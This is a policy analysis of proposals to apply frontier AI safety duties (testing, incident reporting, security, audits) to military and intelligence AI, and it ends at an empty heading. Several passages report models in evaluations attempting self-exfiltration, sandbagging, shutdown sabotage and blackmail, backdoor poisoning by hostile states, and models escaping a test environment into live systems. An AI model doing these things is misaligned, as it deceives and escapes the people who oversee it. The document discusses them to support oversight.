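# Proposals to Apply Frontier Safety Requirements to National-Security AI

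## What the proposals ask for, and the gap they aim to close

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Over the past few years, governments and legislators in several countries have drawn up frontier safety requirements for the companies that build these models. The requirements include testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents, protecting models from theft, publishing safety plans and allowing outside audits. They seldom apply to the armed forces or intelligence agencies, because AI laws often contain a national-security exemption, which excludes defence, military or intelligence AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Several proposals, most of them American, would extend evaluations, incident reporting and safety standards to the frontier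 models that defence and intelligence agencies use.

Legislators define "frontier" AI in different ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described the main approach of the time, which was to apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more computing operations than a threshold such as 10^26. Regulators use this count as a proxy for danger because a model's abilities often become known only after training, or even after release. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, sets no such threshold and would have the Secretary of Defense designate frontier models by their relevance to national security.

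### The duties, with an example of each

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In October 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, recommended a set of evaluations to the US defence and intelligence agencies. One checks for self-exfiltration by giving the model a chance to copy what look like its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) to an outside server and recording whether it tries. Another checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) lists eight behaviours of this kind. Evaluators can catch a model misbehaving, but Pistillo and Stix acknowledged that no evaluation yet guarantees a model will behave as its developers or users intend.

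Incident reporting requires a developer to notify a public body soon after something goes wrong. Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed this requirement for the Pentagon's large AI contractors in October 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, contractors would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights after discovering it, and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour in the model. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, a weaker civilian counterpart, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

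Congress has already ordered a security standard for military AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, directs the Department of Defense to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework must cover source code, model weights and threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the data a model learns from. The department must then write the framework into its contracting rules. On how strict such a standard should be, Belfield pointed to a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, whose top levels describe protection against hostile states. By his account, no company had reached the third level as of September 2024.

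The nearest example of an outside audit is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and at a later meeting agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian article drawing on Reuters, also reports that an independent committee of each company's board must meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

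### How frontier models reach defence and intelligence users

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These were Other Transaction agreements, which agencies use for prototypes and which fall outside ordinary procurement rules. The companies agreed to develop custom versions of their models for classified settings. Pistillo and Stix noted that they would do this partly by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the Pentagon's own data.

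Everyday use of AI at the Pentagon came through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In September the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for some 3 million military and civilian staff, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Later that month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, said the platform had up to 2 million users a week, compared with perhaps 80,000 people using AI anywhere in the department before it opened (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The daily and weekly figures are not directly comparable, but both are more than fifteen times that earlier estimate.

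Some of this is office work and some is closer to operations. A Pentagon task force working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quoted the task force's lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, on how his team builds such tools on GenAI.mil and Maven Smart System, a platform for battlefield data.

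In May 2026, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to deploy frontier AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as quoted by Vincent. Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, was not among them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June to govern AI in defence and intelligence, also lets agencies customise commercial models, or develop AI internally where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. It orders a plan for high-security computing facilities and for an AI test range. This matters for drafting rules because a model that an agency has fine-tuned on secret data is not exactly the model its developer tested, and a model that an agency trains itself has no commercial developer to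 bear a duty.

### The gap

Suppose a company sells a model to the public and installs a copy on a classified network. Depending on the state or country, it may have to test the public version, publish a safety plan and report incidents. US federal law adds little. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, but participation is voluntary, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) pointed out. A binding federal minimum was still a draft in November, when Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* described it as a federal floor that would generally leave equally protective state laws in place.

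The copy on the classified network may face none of these duties, though NSPM-11 does require "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the defence and intelligence agencies. But the agencies that use the models also write the test methods, White House officials review those methods, and the memorandum leaves reporting requirements to a later policy. The gap is therefore less about whether models are tested than about who designs the tests, who sees the results and whether anyone outside the agency learns of a failure.

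Civilian researchers often leave out military AI too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) acknowledges that military applications are an important part of the subject but excludes them from its survey of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent of those countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in civilian AI, which is a reason not to treat civilian governance as a finished template.

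### Three families of proposals

Most of the legislative activity concerns the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so it is the most dependable way to impose a new duty on the Pentagon. Section 1501 of the FY2027 version, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. The law-firm alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) described the programme as the first of its kind, with provisions for protected disclosures and many details still vague. Section 1512 would bring new models to Pentagon platforms faster. The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, as MeriTalk reported in *House Armed Services Committee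 Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. By early December, negotiators from both chambers expected to release a final text within days, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The Senate bills belong to this family too, although Gillibrand and Banks wrote them as separate measures. Gillibrand's June bill would bar the Pentagon from "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, nuclear weapons and cyber operations outside its own networks, until a very senior official had found in writing that testing, legal review and fallback procedures were in place. The October bill with Banks would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. In explaining that bill, Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed insider threats and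 foreign theft. A reporting duty serves both purposes, which helps explain why they share a bill. Outside Congress, backers include the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and With Honor, an organisation that supports veterans in Congress. Allison McManus made the think tank's case in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) included a proposal to make the Pentagon's AI chief formally responsible for addressing threats from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

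Another group of proposals would keep existing AI rules but narrow the exemption, so that a rule covers, for example, a dual-use model (one that serves both civilian and military or intelligence purposes) even when a defence agency is the customer. Civil-liberties organisations are the main backers. European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law campaigned against a blanket exemption in the EU's AI Act, and lawyers at the Brennan Center for Justice and the American Civil Liberties Union have criticised similar carve-outs in the United States. The nearest official step is in NSPM-11, which tells officials to write an AI policy for national-security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, military command and similar missions. The policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian requirements "to the extent appropriate". That wording leaves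 the exemption intact and lets the officials decide how consistent the policy should be. The Electronic Privacy Information Center expected little protection from the memorandum, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service.

Ordinary auditors cannot examine classified systems, so the remaining proposals call for a cleared reviewer, a person or body with the necessary security clearances and enough independence to report bad news. The Brennan Center is again a leading backer, and its lawyers have looked to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that examines counter-terrorism programmes, as a model. Neither the senior Pentagon official in Gillibrand's bill nor the auditors under the White House accord would fill the role as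 they stand, because the official belongs to the department whose system is under review and the companies choose and hire the auditors.

### The case for extension

Pistillo and Stix built their argument on misalignment, in which a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intended, and on scheming, in which a model pursues such goals while hiding them. The more a model has access to, the more damage it can do. In a chat window, a scheming model can mislead one person. With access to an intelligence database, it could send secrets to people without clearances, and with access to military networks, it could sabotage a task or resist operators who tried to switch it off. Government work may also make misalignment more likely. Developers train models to follow published principles, for example on privacy or avoiding severe harm, and a request for help with surveillance,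 offensive hacking or weapons research can conflict with them. A model that followed its developer's principles in such a case would be misaligned with its user.

A hostile state could reach the same result by deliberately poisoning a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. The evidence Pistillo and Stix had in October 2025 came mostly from controlled simulations, where models had tried to sabotage their own shutdown, copy out their weights and blackmail the people about to replace them. They judged that scheming in models at the time might pose no imminent danger, but they worried about more capable successors with more access. That access is growing. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. She said the department was combining AI-driven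 targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its weapons policy "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy needed updating, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. When a public model fails, customers complain, academics reproduce the fault, and journalists and competitors take note. A classified deployment has none of these observers, so a fault can last as long as insiders fail to notice it or choose not to report it. The remedies can also be secret. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August on undisclosed safety measures that the administration was working out with AI companies, while lawmakers attacked its approach as ad hoc. A duty to report to Congress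 or to a cleared reviewer would restore some of the outside scrutiny that classification removes.

Supporters also argue that the requirements serve the military's own interest, because commanders will not rely on a model they distrust and Congress will not keep paying for one. Pistillo and Stix share the view that agencies must show a model is reliable before it can be widely adopted, and that agencies that skip this step will see their projects stall.

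### The case against extension

The main objection to the proposals is that they would cause delay. Michael told the same hearing that the United States led China by six to twelve months. If so, a review that held back each new model for three months would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, while Chinese forces would be under no matching obligation. NSPM-11 rests on this reasoning. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Stanley has called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament". He was answering calls to slow development itself, which go further than any of the testing and reporting proposals, but opponents can apply the same logic to any delay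 that only one side accepts.

The armed forces already test the new systems they field, first in controlled conditions (developmental testing) and then in conditions like those of real use (operational testing). Commanders also answer for the outcome in a way that software companies do not. Section 1513 of the FY2026 law added a security framework, and NSPM-11 orders standard test methods for national-security AI. Pistillo and Stix themselves recommended running their evaluations through these existing channels. Opponents can fairly ask why Congress should build a parallel regime when the Pentagon could add new tests to its existing one.

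Reporting creates new sensitive information. A foreign adversary could use a file of incidents involving military AI to find ways to defeat it, and each additional reader is another target for foreign intelligence services. Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon would hold, in one place, details of each large contractor's security practices and of who has access to its model weights. Removing the sensitive parts may not be enough. Garrett Lee, an executive at the software company Broadcom, gave the example of an AI system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected, to forecast which units will soon be unfit to fight, which no single document revealed. A foreign analyst could similarly piece together sensitive information from several harmless-looking incident reports.

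Civilian standards may also measure the wrong things. A civilian evaluator treats skill at hacking computer networks as a warning sign, while a cyber command may want the model for that skill. A harder conflict is over who controls the model. Civilian safety practice relies on developers to patch, restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval, since a safety update in the middle of an operation could cost lives.

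## Deciding which models, agencies and activities are covered

The strength of the objections about delay and secrecy depends on what a rule covers. A duty on the company that sells a model does not restrict the soldier using it, while a duty attached to each military use can delay an operation. Most existing laws avoid the problem by exempting defence and intelligence work, but their wording differs, and some exempt less than people often assume.

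### What existing laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems that companies or authorities sell, deploy or use "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor working for a defence ministry as well as the ministry itself. Under the same paragraph, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

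The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for dual-use systems, as Recital 24 explains. The recital guides interpretation but is not binding. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the armed forces' own use of that system stays outside it. If a police force uses a system built for the military, the police must make sure that it complies.

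The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them, and it places duties on developers that put such models on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then also evaluate the model, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the article's research exclusions mention both systems and models. On a literal reading, a developer keeps its duties for a model that it also sells to a defence ministry. A government could argue that the clause on national-security powers protects its models too.

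The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law. A state may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4), by contrast, excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

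The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memorandum and the April 2025 replacement both exclude AI that is part of a national-security system. Federal law defines such systems mainly by function. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons and other work critical to a military or intelligence mission, and any system that handles classified information. Routine administration such as payroll does not count as critical to a mission, so some of the office work on GenAI.mil may still fall under OMB's rules.

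*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security in 2024, describes the protections lost through the national-security exclusion. Civilian agencies had to tell people when AI had affected a decision about them and give them a chance to challenge it, but this duty did not cover domestic intelligence programmes or autonomous weapons. Secrecy already hinders court challenges to national-security decisions, and without notice, people may never learn that they have anything to challenge.

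A newer memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, shows that the exclusion can be softened. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. It does not cover national-security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). In October 2026 the Pentagon sent contract templates for enforcing the memorandum to its buyers, including those at Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. It is unclear whether the templates bind national-security systems, but the Pentagon did bring a civilian rule about model behaviour into its own purchasing because the administration wanted it to.

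California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, has no general exemption for companies that sell to the military. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It has two narrower exceptions for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer must assess, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so the Pentagon could displace a state duty by agreeing to a term that contradicts it.

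New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had no comparable exemption for federal activity, but they later rewrote the law to follow California's closely, so it probably treats federal work similarly. Congress could override both laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that a June 2026 discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's November outline would restrict the states less.

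### Ways to narrow an exemption

One option is to cover dual-use models until their use is exclusively military. The EU's AI Act already does this for AI systems. The European Commission's 2021 draft excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In its December 2022 position, the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security and dropped the word "exclusively". The final text restored that word but kept the wider list of purposes.

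Member states defended the exclusion with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. For military systems, the recital adds that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. In reply, civil-liberties organisations could cite the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment on the retention of telephone and internet data, which held that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. But the court also distinguished duties that states place on private companies, which stay within EU law, from what states do directly with their own means. The ruling therefore supports regulating a company that sells a dual-use model much more than regulating a spy agency that runs its own.

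The word "exclusively" gives developers a reason to split a product in two. A company could sell one version to the public and supply another, under a different name, only to the armed forces. The military version would fall outside the Act even if the two shared nearly all their weights. Drafters could prevent this by treating the two versions as one model unless the company can show that their capabilities differ materially.

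One approach is to **exempt the use but not the model**. The developer owes the same duties whoever buys the model, and the government remains free to use it as it likes. The *American AI Security Act*, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, comes close to this. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a review of whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review could last up to 30 days, and officials could extend it by another 30.

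The Trump administration wants such reviews to stay voluntary. Its June executive order, number 14409, expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Mondaq's *AI* (2026) noted. Military users have less reason to object, because the review would take place before a model reaches them. The review would affect them mainly when a developer modified a model for them urgently, and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill limits even that effect by allowing deployment if the government misses its deadline.

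A law can exempt sensitive information from publication without exempting the model from testing. SB 53 is the clearest example. Developers must publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but they must still assess the model. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

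The same design could work for classified models, with a cleared reviewer reading the full version. *Just Security* recommends something similar for reports on national-security AI, and would require the overseer to seek to have them declassified. Defence officials can object that even a secret file of weaknesses is worth stealing. That is a better reason to limit who holds the file than to skip the tests, since the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down.

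**Requiring a written justification for each exemption.** European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued for judging national-security exclusions case by case rather than by a blanket rule. American law already works this way in places. Section 1532 of the FY2026 NDAA bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign companies, but lets the Secretary of Defense grant case-by-case waivers for purposes including research, training, evaluation and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous-weapons directive to Congress, including the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

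The grounds for an exception in section 1532 are so broad that many military projects could meet one of them, so requiring case-by-case decisions may restrain little. Section 1061 lets the Pentagon waive its own directive for any reason, but Congress learns the reason and the waiver's expected duration. A drafter who can get only one of these requirements, case-by-case decisions or reporting, should probably choose reporting, because it lets Congress notice when an exception has become routine.

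The Biden administration's 2024 rules on national-security AI let officials waive a safeguard for a particular system if they recorded in writing why the safeguard would create unacceptable obstacles or risks. In June 2026, NSPM-11 replaced the directive behind those rules, which Lau and colleagues describe as centred on civil rights and privacy. The White House criticized its predecessors' approach as bureaucratic, and a separate written decision for every exception is the kind of paperwork it was objecting to.

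Defining a replacement rule by purpose can leave some exempted systems uncovered. *Just Security* points out that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may review only counterterrorism programmes, which could leave out AI used to track racial-justice protesters or in counterintelligence cases against Chinese Americans. It proposes a new overseer with a mandate over all AI in national-security systems, the same category that the budget office excludes. Because the mandate would use the exemption's own definition, the new overseer would cover every exempted system.

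### How far S. 4656 reaches

U.S. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* (S. 4656) uses different triggers for different duties. Reporting depends on whether a company supplies a frontier model, while the need for a senior official's approval depends on how the Pentagon uses AI, whether or not it is frontier AI.

A model counts as frontier when the Secretary of Defense designates it because of its "scale, capability, operational use, or potential for misuse". The Secretary must consult the Pentagon's chief AI officer and, "as appropriate", the Secretary of Commerce. This flexibility helps the bill stay useful as models change, since a training-compute threshold can miss an efficient model that turns out to be dangerous. But it also lets the largest customer for military AI decide which of its suppliers bear the duty. The bill also sets no deadline for the first designation.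 The Pentagon would have to put reporting clauses into contracts within months of enactment, but the clauses would not bind any company until it had designated a model, because no company would meet the definition of a covered contractor before then. A deadline, or an initial list in the statute, would fix this.

The definition of a covered contract is broad. It includes training, fine-tuning, evaluation, hosting and integration, and its final phrase, "or other agreement", should cover the Other Transaction agreements through which the Pentagon has bought frontier AI. A covered contractor is any entity that "develops or provides" a frontier model under such an agreement, so a cloud company that resells another firm's model would also qualify.

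Once a company qualifies, the clause covers incidents relating to any model or system the company developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted or provided, not only the product it sold. If hackers stole the weights of a purely civilian model from a company with one Pentagon contract, the company would have to report the theft to the Pentagon. Some categories are narrower, such as supply-chain compromises, which count only if they could reasonably affect what the Pentagon receives.

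The section on reporting concerns contractors, but one subsection also applies to the Pentagon. The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees of a covered incident that the Department discovers on its own, and the definition of an incident does not require a contractor's involvement. This makes the proposal one of the few that would apply to models the government trains. The subsection's cross-reference needs correcting, because it refers to contractors' reports "under subsection (b)", which deals with guidance, but contractors report under subsection (c).

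A "high-consequence" use needs written clearance before operational deployment from an official of at least under-secretary rank or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Section 3 lists the uses that automatically count as high-consequence, including autonomous weapons. The definitions in section 2 also mention decision support in time-sensitive operations and mission-critical logistics. Pentagon lawyers could argue that these additional uses are covered only if the Secretary designates them, while congressional lawyers could argue that the definition already includes them. Using the same list in both sections would remove the ambiguity. Section 6 bars AI from selecting nuclear targets or executing a launch, even with approval.

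Operational deployment means use in a real military mission or activity. It excludes testing, training, evaluation and experiments "conducted in a controlled environment". The exclusion makes sense because officials need evidence from testing to decide whether to approve a system. But it depends on the environment actually being controlled. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in an evaluation it believed to be isolated, had obtained credentials and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the episode largely to failures of containment and human oversight. A similar escape from a Pentagon test range would involve a system that no senior official had yet approved.

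S. 4656 would require a report after such an event, because unauthorised autonomous action is a covered incident, and the report would have to identify the training or evaluation environment affected. To prevent such an event, the bill could define a controlled environment as one whose isolation has been tested by someone independent of the project. Experiments on networks connected to the internet would then need approval or stronger isolation, while ordinary laboratory work could continue.

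The bill's restrictions on autonomous weapons apply much earlier, starting at development. The Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" them outside listed exceptions, such as defending a base against missile attack. A certification for an excepted weapon must also describe substantial changes to its algorithms since the last certification. The general approval rule has no such provision, so the bill does not clearly require a second approval if an approved targeting application switches to a newer underlying model. That is a serious omission because companies update their models often.

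The bill would apply only to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and several other intelligence agencies, but not the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Even for the NSA, the approval rule may have limited effect, because it covers only operational deployment. That term refers to military missions and activities, and much foreign-intelligence analysis is arguably neither. The bill's limits on using AI to track or profile people in the United States are not restricted to operational deployment and would apply to the whole Department.

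### Spending thresholds and other ways to define who is covered

S. 5601, which Banks and Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026, identifies companies by their contract value and AI research spending, and does not define a frontier model. The Vanguard USA (2026) sets out a two-part test. A company must hold or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent, together with its affiliates, at least $1 billion on AI research in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did.

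The second part stops companies from avoiding the rule by selling through an intermediary. A defence contractor that had never trained a model, but had built a $150 million targeting tool on one from OpenAI or Google, would be covered. The thresholds also exempt small suppliers and leave little to the Secretary's discretion. Their weakness is that spending is only loosely related to danger. A capable model from a company that had spent $700 million would not be covered, while routine software for sorting maintenance records could help bring a large technology company under the rule.

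The contract threshold needs to specify whether it applies to an agreement's ceiling or the amount spent. The $200 million figure in each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements is a ceiling, and a weak guide to what the department would pay. The text should also name Other Transaction agreements, as S. 4656 in effect does. A company that supplied its model almost free, hoping for later business, would fall below the threshold however many soldiers used it. In that case, the number of users or access to classified data would be a better trigger.

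The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas, uses the same term as the Senate bill, "covered artificial intelligence contractor", for a much larger group. It includes any contractor, regardless of contract value, that develops, maintains or operates AI for the Pentagon and has access to AI systems or related technical information. The amendment would impose no duties on these companies. The Pentagon would issue only explicitly voluntary guidance on insider threats. If negotiators combined Jackson's definition with the Senate bill's duties, those duties would apply to hundreds of small firms. If they instead combined the Senate's definition with Jackson's voluntary guidance, the law would cover large companies without requiring them to do anything.

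Section 1501 of the House defence bill, on AI incidents inside the Pentagon, covers the most activities. According to the law-firm alert *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, its reporting programme would include incidents and vulnerabilities from "development, testing, procurement, fielding, or operation". A failure during training would therefore count even if nobody deployed the system.

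Other bills would let someone other than the Pentagon decide which models are covered. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would have the Department of Commerce designate models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would report dangerous behaviour and theft to Commerce, which could share the reports with intelligence agencies, as described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce has less of a stake than the Pentagon in keeping military AI projects on schedule, but it also knows less about how the military uses the models.

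A U.S. Senate (2026) text on the website of Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. The wording about modification matters for classified work because it allows an evaluator to consider what a model could do after a few weeks of fine-tuning on military data, even if the commercial version might look harmless. However, the text concerns testing before public release, so it would not reach a model that a company built only for the government. Executive Order 14409 also defines its models by capability, but the cybersecurity benchmarks that determine coverage are classified, so a company may have to ask the government whether its own model is covered.

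### One model in four settings

Suppose an American company has spent $3 billion on AI research in three years and sells a frontier model to the public. Under a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, it also fine-tunes a copy of the model on secret data for a classified network. The Pentagon's own staff train a large model from scratch in a government facility, and CIA analysts use the company's commercial model on the agency's own systems. For the two European instruments, the table treats the Pentagon as a member state's defence ministry and the CIA as its foreign-intelligence service.

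| Rule | Public commercial model | Fine-tuned classified copy | Model trained inside the defence department | Intelligence agency's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to the developer | Outside, if its use is exclusively military | Outside | Outside; the developer keeps its duties for the public model |
| Council of Europe convention | States must address the risks | Outside, as national defence | Outside, as national defence | Each state may choose to apply it |
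| US budget office memoranda | Apply when a civilian agency uses it | Outside | Outside, if part of a national-security system | Outside |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | Applies on paper, subject to redactions and conflicting contract terms | Outside | No duty on the agency |
| S. 4656: reporting | Company reports, if the Secretary has designated a model it supplies | Company reports | Department tells Congress of incidents it discovers | No duty on the CIA; the NSA is part of the Department |
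| S. 4656: approval | No | Only for high-consequence operational use | Only for high-consequence operational use | No for the CIA; uncertain for the NSA |
| S. 5601 | Company reports on its security | Company reports on its security | Outside, unless a covered contractor takes part | No duty on the agency |
| House section 1501 | Only when the Department uses it | Applies | Applies | Outside for the CIA |
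| American AI Security Act | NSA reviews it before release | NSA reviews it if the changes are "substantial" | Unclear whether an agency counts as a developer | No duty on the agency |

The public model is the easiest case because nearly every rule that imposes a duty on developers covers it. S. 4656 and S. 5601 would give the Pentagon information about a product that many civilians also use.

Whether the fine-tuned copy is covered depends on whether a rule treats it as a new model. SB 53 adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so the copy passes the 10^26 threshold if its parent did. Giving the copy to the Pentagon would probably count as deploying a substantially modified model, which requires a new public report. The company could redact most of that report, or agree to a contract term that prevents the report. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill,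 the Commerce Department's regulations would have to say whether a few weeks of fine-tuning on intelligence data is a "substantial" modification. They should treat it as one, because the developer's original tests may not predict how the model behaves after training on material that its testers were not cleared to see.

Models that the Pentagon trains itself face the fewest rules. Laws that regulate through contracts don't apply because there is no contractor, and states cannot directly regulate a federal agency. Only S. 4656 and section 1501 clearly cover these models, and only S. 4656 would require a senior official's approval before certain uses. A drafter who wants agencies and companies treated equally should apply the developer's duties to whoever trains the model, "including any federal department or agency". The agency would then have to run the same evaluations as a company and send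 the results to someone outside the team that built the model. This wording would also help with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because there might be no supplier to report on a model that a military unit had downloaded and modified.

Under S. 4656, the company would have to report some serious faults in its model even if they first appeared on CIA systems, unless classification rules forbid it. The CIA itself would have no duties under any rule in the table. Extending the bill from "the Department" to every agency that operates a national-security system would close that gap, but it would also involve more committees. The bill's notices now go only to the armed services committees. The intelligence committees, which oversee the CIA, would expect a say in the bill and might prefer a separate one.

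## Choosing between a statute, a contract clause and a directive

After deciding which models and agencies a rule covers, a drafter must choose its legal form. If the rule requires a model to pass certain tests before the armed forces use it, Congress could enact it in the annual defence bill or in a general law on frontier AI. The Pentagon could write it into its purchasing regulations or into a contract with a single company. The President or the Secretary of Defense could order it immediately. The choice determines whom the requirement binds and who can set it aside.

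| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it takes effect | What happens on breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA provision | The Pentagon, and companies mainly through rules the Pentagon then writes | Law on signature, but most duties fall due months or years later | Letters, hearings and tougher terms in the next bill; under a limit on funds, spending stops | Congress, by another law |
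| General frontier-AI statute | Developers, whoever their customers are; agencies only if the text names them | Often years to pass, then months to start | Civil penalties | The legislature; Congress can also override a state law |
| Clause in defence contracts | Companies that sign it | At once in a new contract; often years for a department-wide regulation | Lost payments, termination, lawsuits over false claims | The Pentagon, by waiver or a new regulation |
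| Success condition in an Other Transaction agreement | One company | On signature | No production award | The Pentagon and the company, by amendment |
| Directive | Officials and troops | Days to months | Internal discipline; outsiders can seldom enforce it | Whoever issued it, or a successor |

### Directives

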